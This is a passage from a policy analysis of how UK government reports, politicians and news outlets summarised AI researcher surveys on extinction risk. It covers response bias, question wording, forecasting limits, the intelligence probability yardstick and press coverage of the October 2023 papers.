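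For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Several groups were underrepresented among the respondents, but those groups' answers were mostly similar to other respondents'.

| Group | Participation | Answers of those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% on the direct extinction questions, the same as for academics |
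| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median of 10% on the direct questions among those with a first degree from Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

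Margaret Mitchell was right that senior researchers respond less often, but their absence probably had little effect on the result. The shortage of respondents in Asia may even have made the survey's results less alarming than those of a representative sample. One group's answers support the critics. Only 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their current field put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. All these comparisons assume that researchers who ignored the invitation think like similar researchers who accepted it.

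AI Impacts also has evidence on whether people worried about AI drove the result. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10% chose "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken part to draw attention to it.

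That argument defends the median better than other statistics. On the direct questions, respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. If such people were overrepresented, they could have raised the mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10%. The difference appears far larger in an appendix table in Grace and colleagues, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Officials should not cite the 71% until someone resolves the discrepancy.

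Some researchers refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them gave such reasons. AI Impacts says the poll suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though it doubts the figure is that high.

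Even if it is right and all of these people would have answered below 5%, 53% of all reachable researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The median would therefore still be at least 5%, though narrowly. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that participation bias explains the whole result. But it doesn't establish that 5% is exactly right, and Zhang and colleagues found 2% in a similar population in 2019, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

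### How much the wording changes the answers

Dietterich also objected that some questions tell respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or a time frame.

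Since AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, anyone can check how much such choices matter. The table compares versions from the 2023 survey.

| Difference in wording | Results | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents name years, or estimate probabilities for fixed years | 50% arrival date 17 or 34 years away | 17 years |
| Machines can do every task, or every occupation | 50% date of 2047 or 2116 | 69 years |
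| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, or from inability to control AI | Median of 5% or 10%; 47% or 51% gave at least 10% | 5 points in the median, 4 in the share |
| The same from AI advances at any time, or within 100 years | Median of 5% for both; 47% or 41% gave at least 10% | None in the median, 6 points in the share |
| The same from AI advances, or an "extremely bad" outcome as one of five | Median of 5% for both; mean of 16.2% or 9% | None in the median, 7 points in the mean |

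The last row counts against Dietterich's objection. Respondents are asked to assume human-level machine intelligence only in the question with five outcomes, which produced the lowest mean. The direct questions don't include that assumption, and they produced medians at least as high. His broader complaint is that the survey covers how much to worry and not how to reduce the risk. That is a fair description of the extinction questions, but officials need such questions to learn how worried researchers are.

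The version about control answers part of van Erven's objection, since it gives at least a general mechanism. It also had the highest median, so the added detail did not make respondents less concerned. The difference from the general version may partly be due to chance, which alone would produce a gap of four points or more in the share about one time in ten with groups of 1,321 and 661 people. However, the control version's median was also 10% in 2022, when the general version's was 5%.

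The effects on arrival dates are more serious. The 17-year gap between the two ways of asking is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. People who estimated probabilities for fixed years also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if such apparently unimportant changes matter this much, no single answer is an accurate guide. Comparisons over time are safer because the wording stays the same. Among people who named years, the 50% date moved about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval about 8 to 17 years). An official can therefore be much more confident in the shift toward earlier dates than in the 2047 date itself.

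An experiment reported by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2023 suggests that extinction estimates could be even more fragile. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. If AI researchers reacted as strongly, their 5% estimate would fall to about one in 20 million.

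AI Impacts doubts that researchers would give much lower answers if asked in a "1 in X" format. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, and has no obvious reason to write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher answers. These are good reasons to believe that most respondents did not mean a tiny number. Still, AI Impacts has not tried the "1 in X" format on researchers, and could easily test it on a random group in the next survey.

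Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Their answers were very different from headlines about existential threat. An open question like this shows which risks researchers think of first, whereas AI Impacts named a risk and asked how likely it was. Both surveys can be right, because a researcher may worry most about disinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance.

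Some researchers also suspect that AI Impacts' funders influenced the wording. The survey received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AI Impacts has had support from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk a high priority. AI Impacts replies that funding for this work is easy to find and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The funding could more plausibly have affected the choice of subjects than the answers. The questionnaire and anonymised answers are public, so critics can examine both.

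### Whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more fundamental objection in 2024. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates, whoever supplies them. Narayanan was on the outside panel that reviewed DSIT's main paper in 2023. His role doesn't explain why DSIT left the estimates out, because the panel did not endorse the paper's contents and his essay appeared the following year.

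Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a government's restrictions on people's freedom, such as limits on the open release of AI models, are legitimate only if it can justify them to the people they burden. If the justification is a probability, someone must be able to explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor then consider the possible explanations in turn.

An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are little help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can also calculate some risks from theory, such as the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a theory of technological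 progress and governance. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork presented in numbers.

As evidence, they cite a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

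People sometimes trust a forecaster who cannot explain a prediction because her earlier ones were good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events, and they use two imaginary forecasters to show why. One knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other does the same but never gives a number below 1%, so she greatly overestimates one-in-a-million risks. Call this minimum ε, and suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then differ on only a fraction ε of events, and their scores on those events are almost the same. The number of forecasts needed to tell which of them is better is roughly:

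- 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. With ε at 1%, this is a hundred million forecasts.
- 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. With ε at 1%, this is a trillion forecasts.

The typical survey respondent gave 5%, not 1%. With a minimum of 5%, the same formulas give about 160,000 and 64 million forecasts, still far more than anyone has made. A good record on elections or technology therefore cannot show whether someone exaggerates the chance of extinction.

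AI as Normal Technology applies the argument to the AI Impacts survey. Combining forecasts improves accuracy when individual errors cancel out, but AI researchers may share a bias, since many entered the field because they believe AI can change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the results of simply surveying researchers and publishing the combined numbers "should be ignored by policymakers".

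The best reply is that a survey can accurately record what researchers believe even if their beliefs are poorly founded. The surveys show that some people working in AI do worry about extinction. AI Impacts says people have often assumed that none do, which would be a strong reason for reassurance if it were true. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly accept this use of the surveys. They write that if the estimates merely signal that some group of experts considers the risk significant, "so be it", though they doubt that numbers help. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

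I find the reply convincing for a sentence such as "about half of those who answered gave at least 10%", but it does not justify multiplying 5% by eight billion lives to decide how much a government should spend. It also makes non-response a bigger problem, because a forecast from an unrepresentative group may happen to be accurate, but a badly skewed sample cannot accurately describe opinion in the field.

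AI Impacts also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate a technology, or to leave it alone, already assumes something about its harms and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that officials should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one. Yet their argument that nobody has grounds for a figure such as 5% applies equally to DSIT's "very low", so an official who rejects the surveys for this reason should also avoid verbal estimates.

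### How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to assess than forecasts of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress forecasts can be useful to governments. The AI Impacts series has run long enough to allow a few checks of its progress forecasts.

The combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and no machine had met the survey's demanding definition by the end of that year. This is only very weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. Forecasts for narrower tasks are more informative. Respondents in 2016 gave an even chance that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do this by 2023. DSIT noted, from a wider scoring of the 2016 predictions, that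 some milestones came earlier than predicted and others later.

Later respondents also disagreed with earlier ones. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of them. Between 2022 and 2023, dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. These changes don't measure how accurate the earlier forecasts were, because the later respondents may be wrong too. But where the 2022 and 2023 forecasts differ by many years, they cannot both be close to the truth.

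The predicted order of events also looks doubtful. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Grace and colleagues note that in April 2024 a major review of the field found that AI was still worse than people at competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

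Some of the forecast dates were too early and others too late, so officials cannot correct them by moving them all in one direction. Officials can reasonably cite the dates as rough estimates, which is how AI Impacts recommends treating them. This record is not evidence that the extinction estimates are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that subject specialists have generally forecast less well than trained forecasters, which is a reason to include both groups' estimates where they exist.

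### Which weaknesses the official documents disclosed

None of the documents in the table printed the surveys' extinction estimates, so officials' caveats were about when advanced AI would arrive or about forecasting in general. The White House report relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey, not one by AI Impacts.

| Weakness | Official documents that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Most of the people invited did not answer | DSIT gave response rates for three surveys and noted criticism of the 2022 rate. |
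| Respondents may differ from non-respondents | DSIT said that checks in the two older surveys could not exclude unmeasured bias. GO-Science mentioned possible selection bias. |
| Some samples are small | GO-Science said so. DSIT printed the number of respondents, with errors. |
| Answers depend on wording | GO-Science noted that questions and definitions differed. None of the documents gave the size of the effect. |
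| Experts have a mixed or poor forecasting record | The White House report cited two reviews of past predictions. DSIT, GO-Science and the 2025 International AI Safety Report also discussed the problem. |
| Extinction probabilities have no data or theory behind them | The International AI Safety Report said that methods of managing AI risk do not yield quantitative estimates, but did not apply this to surveys. |
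| "Extinction" questions also cover disempowerment | None known. |
| The survey's funders have an interest in AI risk | None known. GO-Science warned only about the commercial interests of people who predict that AGI is imminent. |

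## Whether "many experts" is a fair summary of the figures

A verbal summary of even a sound survey can mislead. The phrase "many experts consider it very unlikely", for example, doesn't specify how many experts hold the view or what probability they have in mind. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that people can express uncertainty as a precise value, a range or a phrase, and warn that the language of uncertainty may cause confusion. Reporting a single statistic instead can also give a false picture of the field.

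### False balance and invented majorities

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. A television programme that interviews one scientist who accepts a well-established finding and one who rejects it gives the impression that the field is evenly divided, even if 99 in a hundred scientists accept the finding. An official report can make the same mistake with a sentence like "some experts expect a catastrophe and others do not".

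Quoting well-known researchers makes it easier to misjudge how common their views are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) illustrates the range of opinion with two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Their views are not equally common among researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a 25% chance or more, so very few can have been close to Yampolskiy. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave such an outcome a 0% chance.

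DSIT's main paper of 2023 also described two groups, "many experts" who thought loss of control very unlikely and "many other experts" who saw it as a real possibility. If the dividing lines are 5% and 10%, the groups were about equally large. On the 2023 question about long-run impact, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. DSIT's balance was not false in that sense, but describing two opposed groups leaves out the fifth of respondents in between. It also obscures the fact that 64% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome were possible.

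The opposite error is to treat a median as the majority's view. Suppose that five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 60%. The median is 5%, but only one of the five gave that figure, so it would be wrong to say that "most researchers think there is a 5% chance". Most gave at least 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. The 5% is a probability, not a share of researchers. IFLScience, a news site, reported 5% as the mean prediction, but that was the median, and the mean was 16.2%.

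A low median can also give the false impression that most researchers are unconcerned. Most respondents considered extinction improbable, but people can take an improbable danger seriously. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presented respondents with a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 86% thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and 5% thought it was not a real problem. They had just read the case for one side, which may have raised the 86% somewhat. In answer to a separate question, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

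The same survey by Grace and colleagues could also support a sceptical summary. Of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. An official could accurately report either this result or the 70%, but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

### "Highly unlikely" on the UK probability scale

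UK government intelligence analysts make such phrases more precise by using the Probability Yardstick, a list of standard terms that each cover a range of probabilities. GO-Science reproduced it at the end of *Future risks of frontier AI* (Annex A), and the current guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), has essentially the same values.

| Term | Approximate probability |
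|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Intelligence analysts write "unlikely" rather than "30%" because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and an exact figure would look too precise. The numerical range agreed for each term helps readers understand it as the analyst meant it. The ranges also discourage analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which implies a judgement without revealing it. Intelligence practice therefore gives little support to using words that have no agreed numerical meaning.

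In the executive summary of Annex A, GO-Science wrote that many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely", which means 10% to 20% on the probability yardstick at the back of the annex. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had medians of 5% for the general extinction question and 10% for the question about control. The yardstick's term for 5% is "remote chance". A reader who applied the yardstick would therefore conclude that many experts put the risk at two to four times the 5% median. GO-Science presumably meant the phrase to reassure, but read this way it implies a higher risk than the median GO-Science left out.

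GO-Science may not have used the phrase in this sense. Paragraph 87 instead uses "very low likelihood", which is not a term on the yardstick and which most readers would probably take to mean less than 10%. Both sentences report the opinions of experts who may never have seen the scale. But GO-Science used yardstick terms for its own judgements elsewhere, for instance that frontier models are "almost certain" to become more capable. It printed the scale without saying which phrases follow it, so readers have to guess. The comparison with the surveys is also approximate, because GO-Science counted societal collapse as an existential risk, while AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

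Officials could avoid the ambiguity by using yardstick terms only in their defined sense, but this would not make "many experts" precise, because the terms describe how likely an event is. No similar scale exists for the number of people who hold a view. A median is also a poor basis for choosing a term. The median for the general extinction question doubled between 2023 and 2024 because of a small shift in answers, and that would change the description from "remote chance" to "highly unlikely".

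Under the intelligence guidance, analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, which may be more useful for AI risk than the probability alone. They base the rating on their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. An estimate of extinction risk would presumably get a low rating, since it rests on personal judgement about a fast-changing field. "A remote chance, with low confidence" is more informative than "highly unlikely", because it separates the size of the estimate from the quality of the evidence. A government might reasonably ignore a remote risk that engineers have measured but still fund research into a remote risk that nobody understands well.

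### Two summaries that are both true

A verbal summary can reveal little about how the answers were distributed. Of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question in 2023, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The median was 5%, so at least half put it at 5% or less, and at most about 3% gave an answer in between.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Approximate number | Yardstick term |
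|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 50% to 53% | 660 to 700 | Remote chance |
| More than 5% but less than 10% | At most 3% | At most 40 | None |
| 10% or more | 47% | 620 | Highly unlikely, or a term for a higher probability |

An official could write "Many experts think this very unlikely" based on the 660 or more people in the first row, or "Many experts give it at least one chance in ten" based on the 620 in the last. Both would be true, but each omits about half of the respondents, so printing only one would mislead readers. The results available in October 2023 were similar, with 48% of respondents in 2022 giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome.

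The two sentences may even describe some of the same people, because a researcher's answer of 10% counts as "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. Readers who see the sentences side by side will assume there is a disagreement, although part of the difference is in the wording.

Neither sentence shows how far above 10% the estimates go. Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint reports the interquartile range, the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. For the general question, this distance was 19 percentage points. The lower answer can't be below 0%, so the upper one was at least 19%, and at least a quarter of respondents gave that much or more. For the question about inability to control AI, the distance was 29 points, so at least a quarter gave 29% or more. "At least one chance in ten" covers both 10% and 29%, though a government would probably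 treat those two estimates very differently.

The verbal summaries also give no time limit, so someone who reads only that many experts think an existential threat unlikely cannot tell whether they mean this decade or all of the future. According to AI Impacts, the mean estimate was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment at any time and 14.4% within the next hundred years. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and the gap is small enough to be chance, so respondents as a group seem to have placed most of the risk within a century.

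The word "experts" is also vague. Among authors with at least 100 citations, 62% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 56% among those with at least 10,000 citations, and below half among the people who had spent longest in their field. Whether "most experts give it at least a one-in-twenty chance" is true depends on which of these groups the writer counts as experts.

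### What AI researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked respondents to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. They did not ask for probabilities of catastrophe.

They gathered 43,325 papers posted since 2020 in four AI-related sections of an online repository. In the summer of 2024, they e-mailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and offered no payment. The population was broader than that of the AI Impacts surveys because it included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. After they removed incomplete questionnaires and those without consent, 4,260 remained. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey. AI Impacts gives a rate of 4% for the same survey, which is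 consistent with the number in the final dataset.

Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, fewer than named hype about AI (5.1%).

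This result does not contradict a median extinction probability of 5%. The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so neither figure determines the other. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance but 97 of them worried more about something else, the median would be 5% and 3% would name existential risk. If 97 instead considered extinction impossible and three considered it certain, the share who name it might still be 3%, but the median would be 0%.

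A researcher may also have good reasons to worry most about a smaller danger. Misinformation, for example, is already happening, and she may see it in her own work and think she can do something about it. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found the same combination of views. Of the 1,345 respondents asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. The median probability of extinction given by respondents to the survey was 5% or 10%.

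The 3% also depends on how the UCL team divided answers into categories. They counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and had further categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in her article for Responsible AI UK that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. If no answer fell into more than one of these four categories, they would together cover 10.4% of respondents. That is close to the share for malicious use alone, but well below the nearly 25% that the UCL team reached by combining four categories about how people use AI. Under any reasonable grouping, the respondents who worried about advanced AI are therefore a clear minority, though a larger one than 3%.

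### What each kind of question hides

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that prediction surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and gives them no other way to describe the risk. They draw on work in the sociology of technology, which suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. A respondent who has no idea and one who has studied the subject for years may both type 5%, and the published median counts their answers equally.

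The UCL team also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues looked for patterns in how respondents judged risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. This supports the argument that the field does not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, and that questions about a single outcome can miss how people weigh several at once.

Much of the diversity, however, is lost when people report a survey, not when researchers answer it. A journalist or official who gives only the median leaves out the many AI Impacts respondents who saw some chance of both extremes, but the full answers are public. The objection that respondents have no sound basis for a number is harder to answer, and publishing more of the distribution doesn't address it.

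A survey question that asks for people's greatest worry usually records nothing about their other worries. Someone who writes "misinformation" might give extinction a 0% chance or a 30% chance, and might rank it second or not at all. Open questions have the advantage of not suggesting an answer, as asking directly about extinction does, but respondents who don't mention a risk haven't necessarily rejected it.

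The UCL team sometimes conclude more than their question supports. They infer from the answers that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, and a person can expect general intelligence without expecting superintelligence. But the result shows that people's main present worry is weak evidence of what they expect from future AI. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the results, and assume some self-selection among respondents.

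The UCL result supports the claim that few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry, and the AI Impacts result supports the claim that many consider it possible. Citing only the UCL result could make concern about extinction look like a fringe position, while citing only the AI Impacts result could make it look like the field's main concern. A future survey could ask every respondent both questions, which would show how likely extinction seems to researchers whose greatest worry is something else.

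### A model citation

The figures describe opinion more accurately than "many experts" does if a report gives more than one of them. A description in words can be nearly as accurate if it indicates the size of each group. For example, "Respondents were almost evenly divided between those who gave 5% or less and those who gave 10% or more" fairly describes the 2023 answers and is short enough for an executive summary.

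*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a useful model for citing a survey in the main text. It gives the AI Impacts question in full, the number of people who answered it, and the median and mean answers. The audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5%, which differs from the AI researchers' figure by 34 points. Readers are less likely to attribute this difference to disagreement alone because they can see that the event's organisers added a word to the question, offered ranges instead of free numerical answers, and surveyed a self-selected audience more than two years later.

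An official citation also needs a measure of spread and the survey's main limitation. The share who gave at least 10% is easier for most readers to understand than an interquartile range. The choice of limitation depends on the claim. For a statement about how large the risk is, it would be the lack of data or theory behind the estimates. For a statement about what researchers believe, it is that most of those invited did not answer. A model sentence for the second purpose could read:

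In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely progress in AI is to result in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 who answered was 5%, and 47% of them gave at least 10%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey, so these answers may not represent the whole field.

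## How readers took the reports

Many people learn about an official report from a news story or a politician's speech, which usually leaves out most of it. For example, journalists, the prime minister and the chairs of a summit all drew on the same short passage from the 2023 UK papers within about a week. Some readers thought the government was endorsing fears of an AI catastrophe, and others thought it was playing them down.

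The reactions discussed here come from online searches for coverage of the reports. They are neither complete nor a random sample, and most are British, so they show how people could read the official wording but not how most readers responded. People were reacting to that wording or to the prime minister's speech, not to survey results. None of the seven news stories compared below mentions a survey of AI researchers, and neither do the scientists' published comments on the UK papers. The January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of extinction came from journalists reporting on the AI Impacts survey itself.

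### One passage in seven news stories

Journalists quoted GO-Science's statement, in the executive summary of *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. GO-Science added that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely", and listed what AI systems would have to do before they could pose such a threat. Journalists also quoted the version in the body of the annex, which uses the phrase "very low likelihood".

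Three of the stories appeared before Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke about the papers on 26 October 2023: LBC's *Sunak to address benefits and possible existential threat in speech on AI* (2023), supplied by the Press Association news agency; City AM's *No10*; and The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*. Three more followed the speech: LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), also from the Press Association; City AM's *Rishi Sunak*; and The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). That afternoon, The Independent also published Landi's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* (2023), which explained the papers.

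| Story | Published | Threat that nobody can rule out | What experts think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, first story | 25 October, 22:34 | Quoted | "very low likelihood" |
| City AM, first story | Before the speech | Quoted, and in the headline | "highly unlikely" |
| The Journal | 26 October, before the speech | Quoted, and in the headline | "very low likelihood" |
| LBC, second story | 26 October, 13:14 | Paraphrased near the end | Omitted |
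| The Independent | 26 October, after the speech | Quoted | Omitted |
| Landi | 26 October, 13:47 | Quoted | "unlikely" |
| City AM, second story | 26 October, after the speech | Paraphrased | Omitted |

Every story published before the speech included the experts' doubts, but only one of the four published afterward did. This pattern is weaker evidence than the count suggests because The Journal's account of the passage matches the Press Association's almost word for word, leaving two independent newsrooms instead of three. Still, the Press Association and City AM both included the doubts in their first story and omitted them from their second, so a difference between outlets cannot explain the change.

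The most likely explanation is that the news had moved on. On the evening of 25 October the papers were the main news, and reporters had room to describe them. By the next afternoon, Sunak's remarks had replaced them. LBC's second story left out the experts but quoted his assurance that people need not lose sleep over the risk, so any reassurance its readers got came from a politician, not from a description of expert opinion. City AM's second story included neither the experts nor Sunak's assurance.

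Some stories with threatening headlines still presented both sides. The Journal put the threat in its headline and opening sentence, then gave the experts' view in the next paragraph. City AM gave it in the fourth paragraph. People who read only either headline would have missed it.

The two stories on The Independent's site offer the clearest comparison, because they appeared on the same day and quoted nearly the same sentence. The main story quoted the line about an existential threat without the experts' doubts or the conditions that would have to hold. A reader could reasonably conclude that government scientists were alarmed. In the other story, Landi followed the quotation with the experts' view and Sunak's remark about losing sleep, which gives the impression that the risk was remote and the government had mentioned it for completeness.

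Landi's version has a flaw too. It drops the word "highly" from the quotation "many experts see this as unlikely". The paper included the word at the time, since City AM had already quoted it. On the probability scale printed in the same annex, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, so the most balanced of the later stories also implied the highest risk. Landi was probably just shortening the phrase, and few readers would have looked up the scale, but the error shows how easily carefully defined terms can lose their precision when other people quote them.

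The Independent's headline on the extinction story also changed the meaning. Sunak had quoted the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the headline described the risk as "on same scale" as those two. Somebody could agree with the statement, which is about how much attention the dangers deserve, while thinking that nuclear war is far more probable.

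### Who was supposed to be speaking

Several journalists also changed the source of the claims. City AM reported that "experts in the Government Office for Science" maintained that the threat was highly unlikely, which made the office appear to have taken a side in a disagreement it had only reported. GO-Science had attributed this view to "many experts", without naming them or adopting it.

City AM also attributed the warning to "No10", the prime minister's office, though it said further down that the contents were not government policy. The annex has the same disclaimer at the top. A newspaper can therefore present a phrase such as "there is insufficient evidence to rule out", written by an official in a background paper, as the prime minister's position.

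The Press Association introduced the experts' view as "based on sources including UK intelligence", and The Independent made a similar remark about the threat. This attribution probably comes from the UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, which describes the three papers together as drawing on intelligence assessments. But when the government lists the papers individually, it mentions such assessments only for a different one, on generative AI up to 2025. GO-Science describes its own sources as expert engagement and desk research. Readers may have given the passage extra weight because they thought intelligence agencies backed it.

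Journalists could learn little about the balance of opinion from the press release. It mentions "a range of views" about the risks without describing them or indicating how many people hold them. It also dates the papers to Thursday 26 October, although the government posted the release on the 25th and LBC's first story was online that night.

### Sunak's speech

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said at the Royal Society in London that the papers provided "a stark warning". After discussing chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the extinction statement, which he attributed to hundreds of leading AI experts. He immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that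 "some experts think it will never happen at all".

Sunak cited no survey. In his description of the sceptics, GO-Science's "many experts" became "some" and "highly unlikely" became "never", which made them sound fewer and more certain. A researcher who gives an existential catastrophe a 1% chance fits the description in GO-Science's annex but not the one in Sunak's speech. However, Sunak called the risk unlikely in his own voice, whereas GO-Science had only reported that experts thought so.

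He argued that leaders had a responsibility to act anyway, because the consequences would be incredibly serious, however unlikely the risks were, and because so many of the technology's biggest developers were themselves concerned. The first reason resembles DSIT's argument that the risks need research regardless of their likelihood. The second is harder to reconcile with *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, in which GO-Science cautioned that commercial interests were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures say.

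The developers' warnings are weaker evidence than the same warnings would be from people with nothing to gain, because saying that a product might overpower humanity also makes it sound powerful, which can attract investors. Sunak did not mention this problem, although the papers he was presenting did. There is still a case for his view, since a company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation and seems to be speaking against its interests.

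His proposals also left room to disagree about whether he took the catastrophic risk seriously. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for every kind of risk, including the most extreme, and proposed the expert panel that led to the International AI Safety Report. But he also said the UK would not "rush to regulate", and the lack of legislation could be taken as a sign that he did not take the risk seriously.

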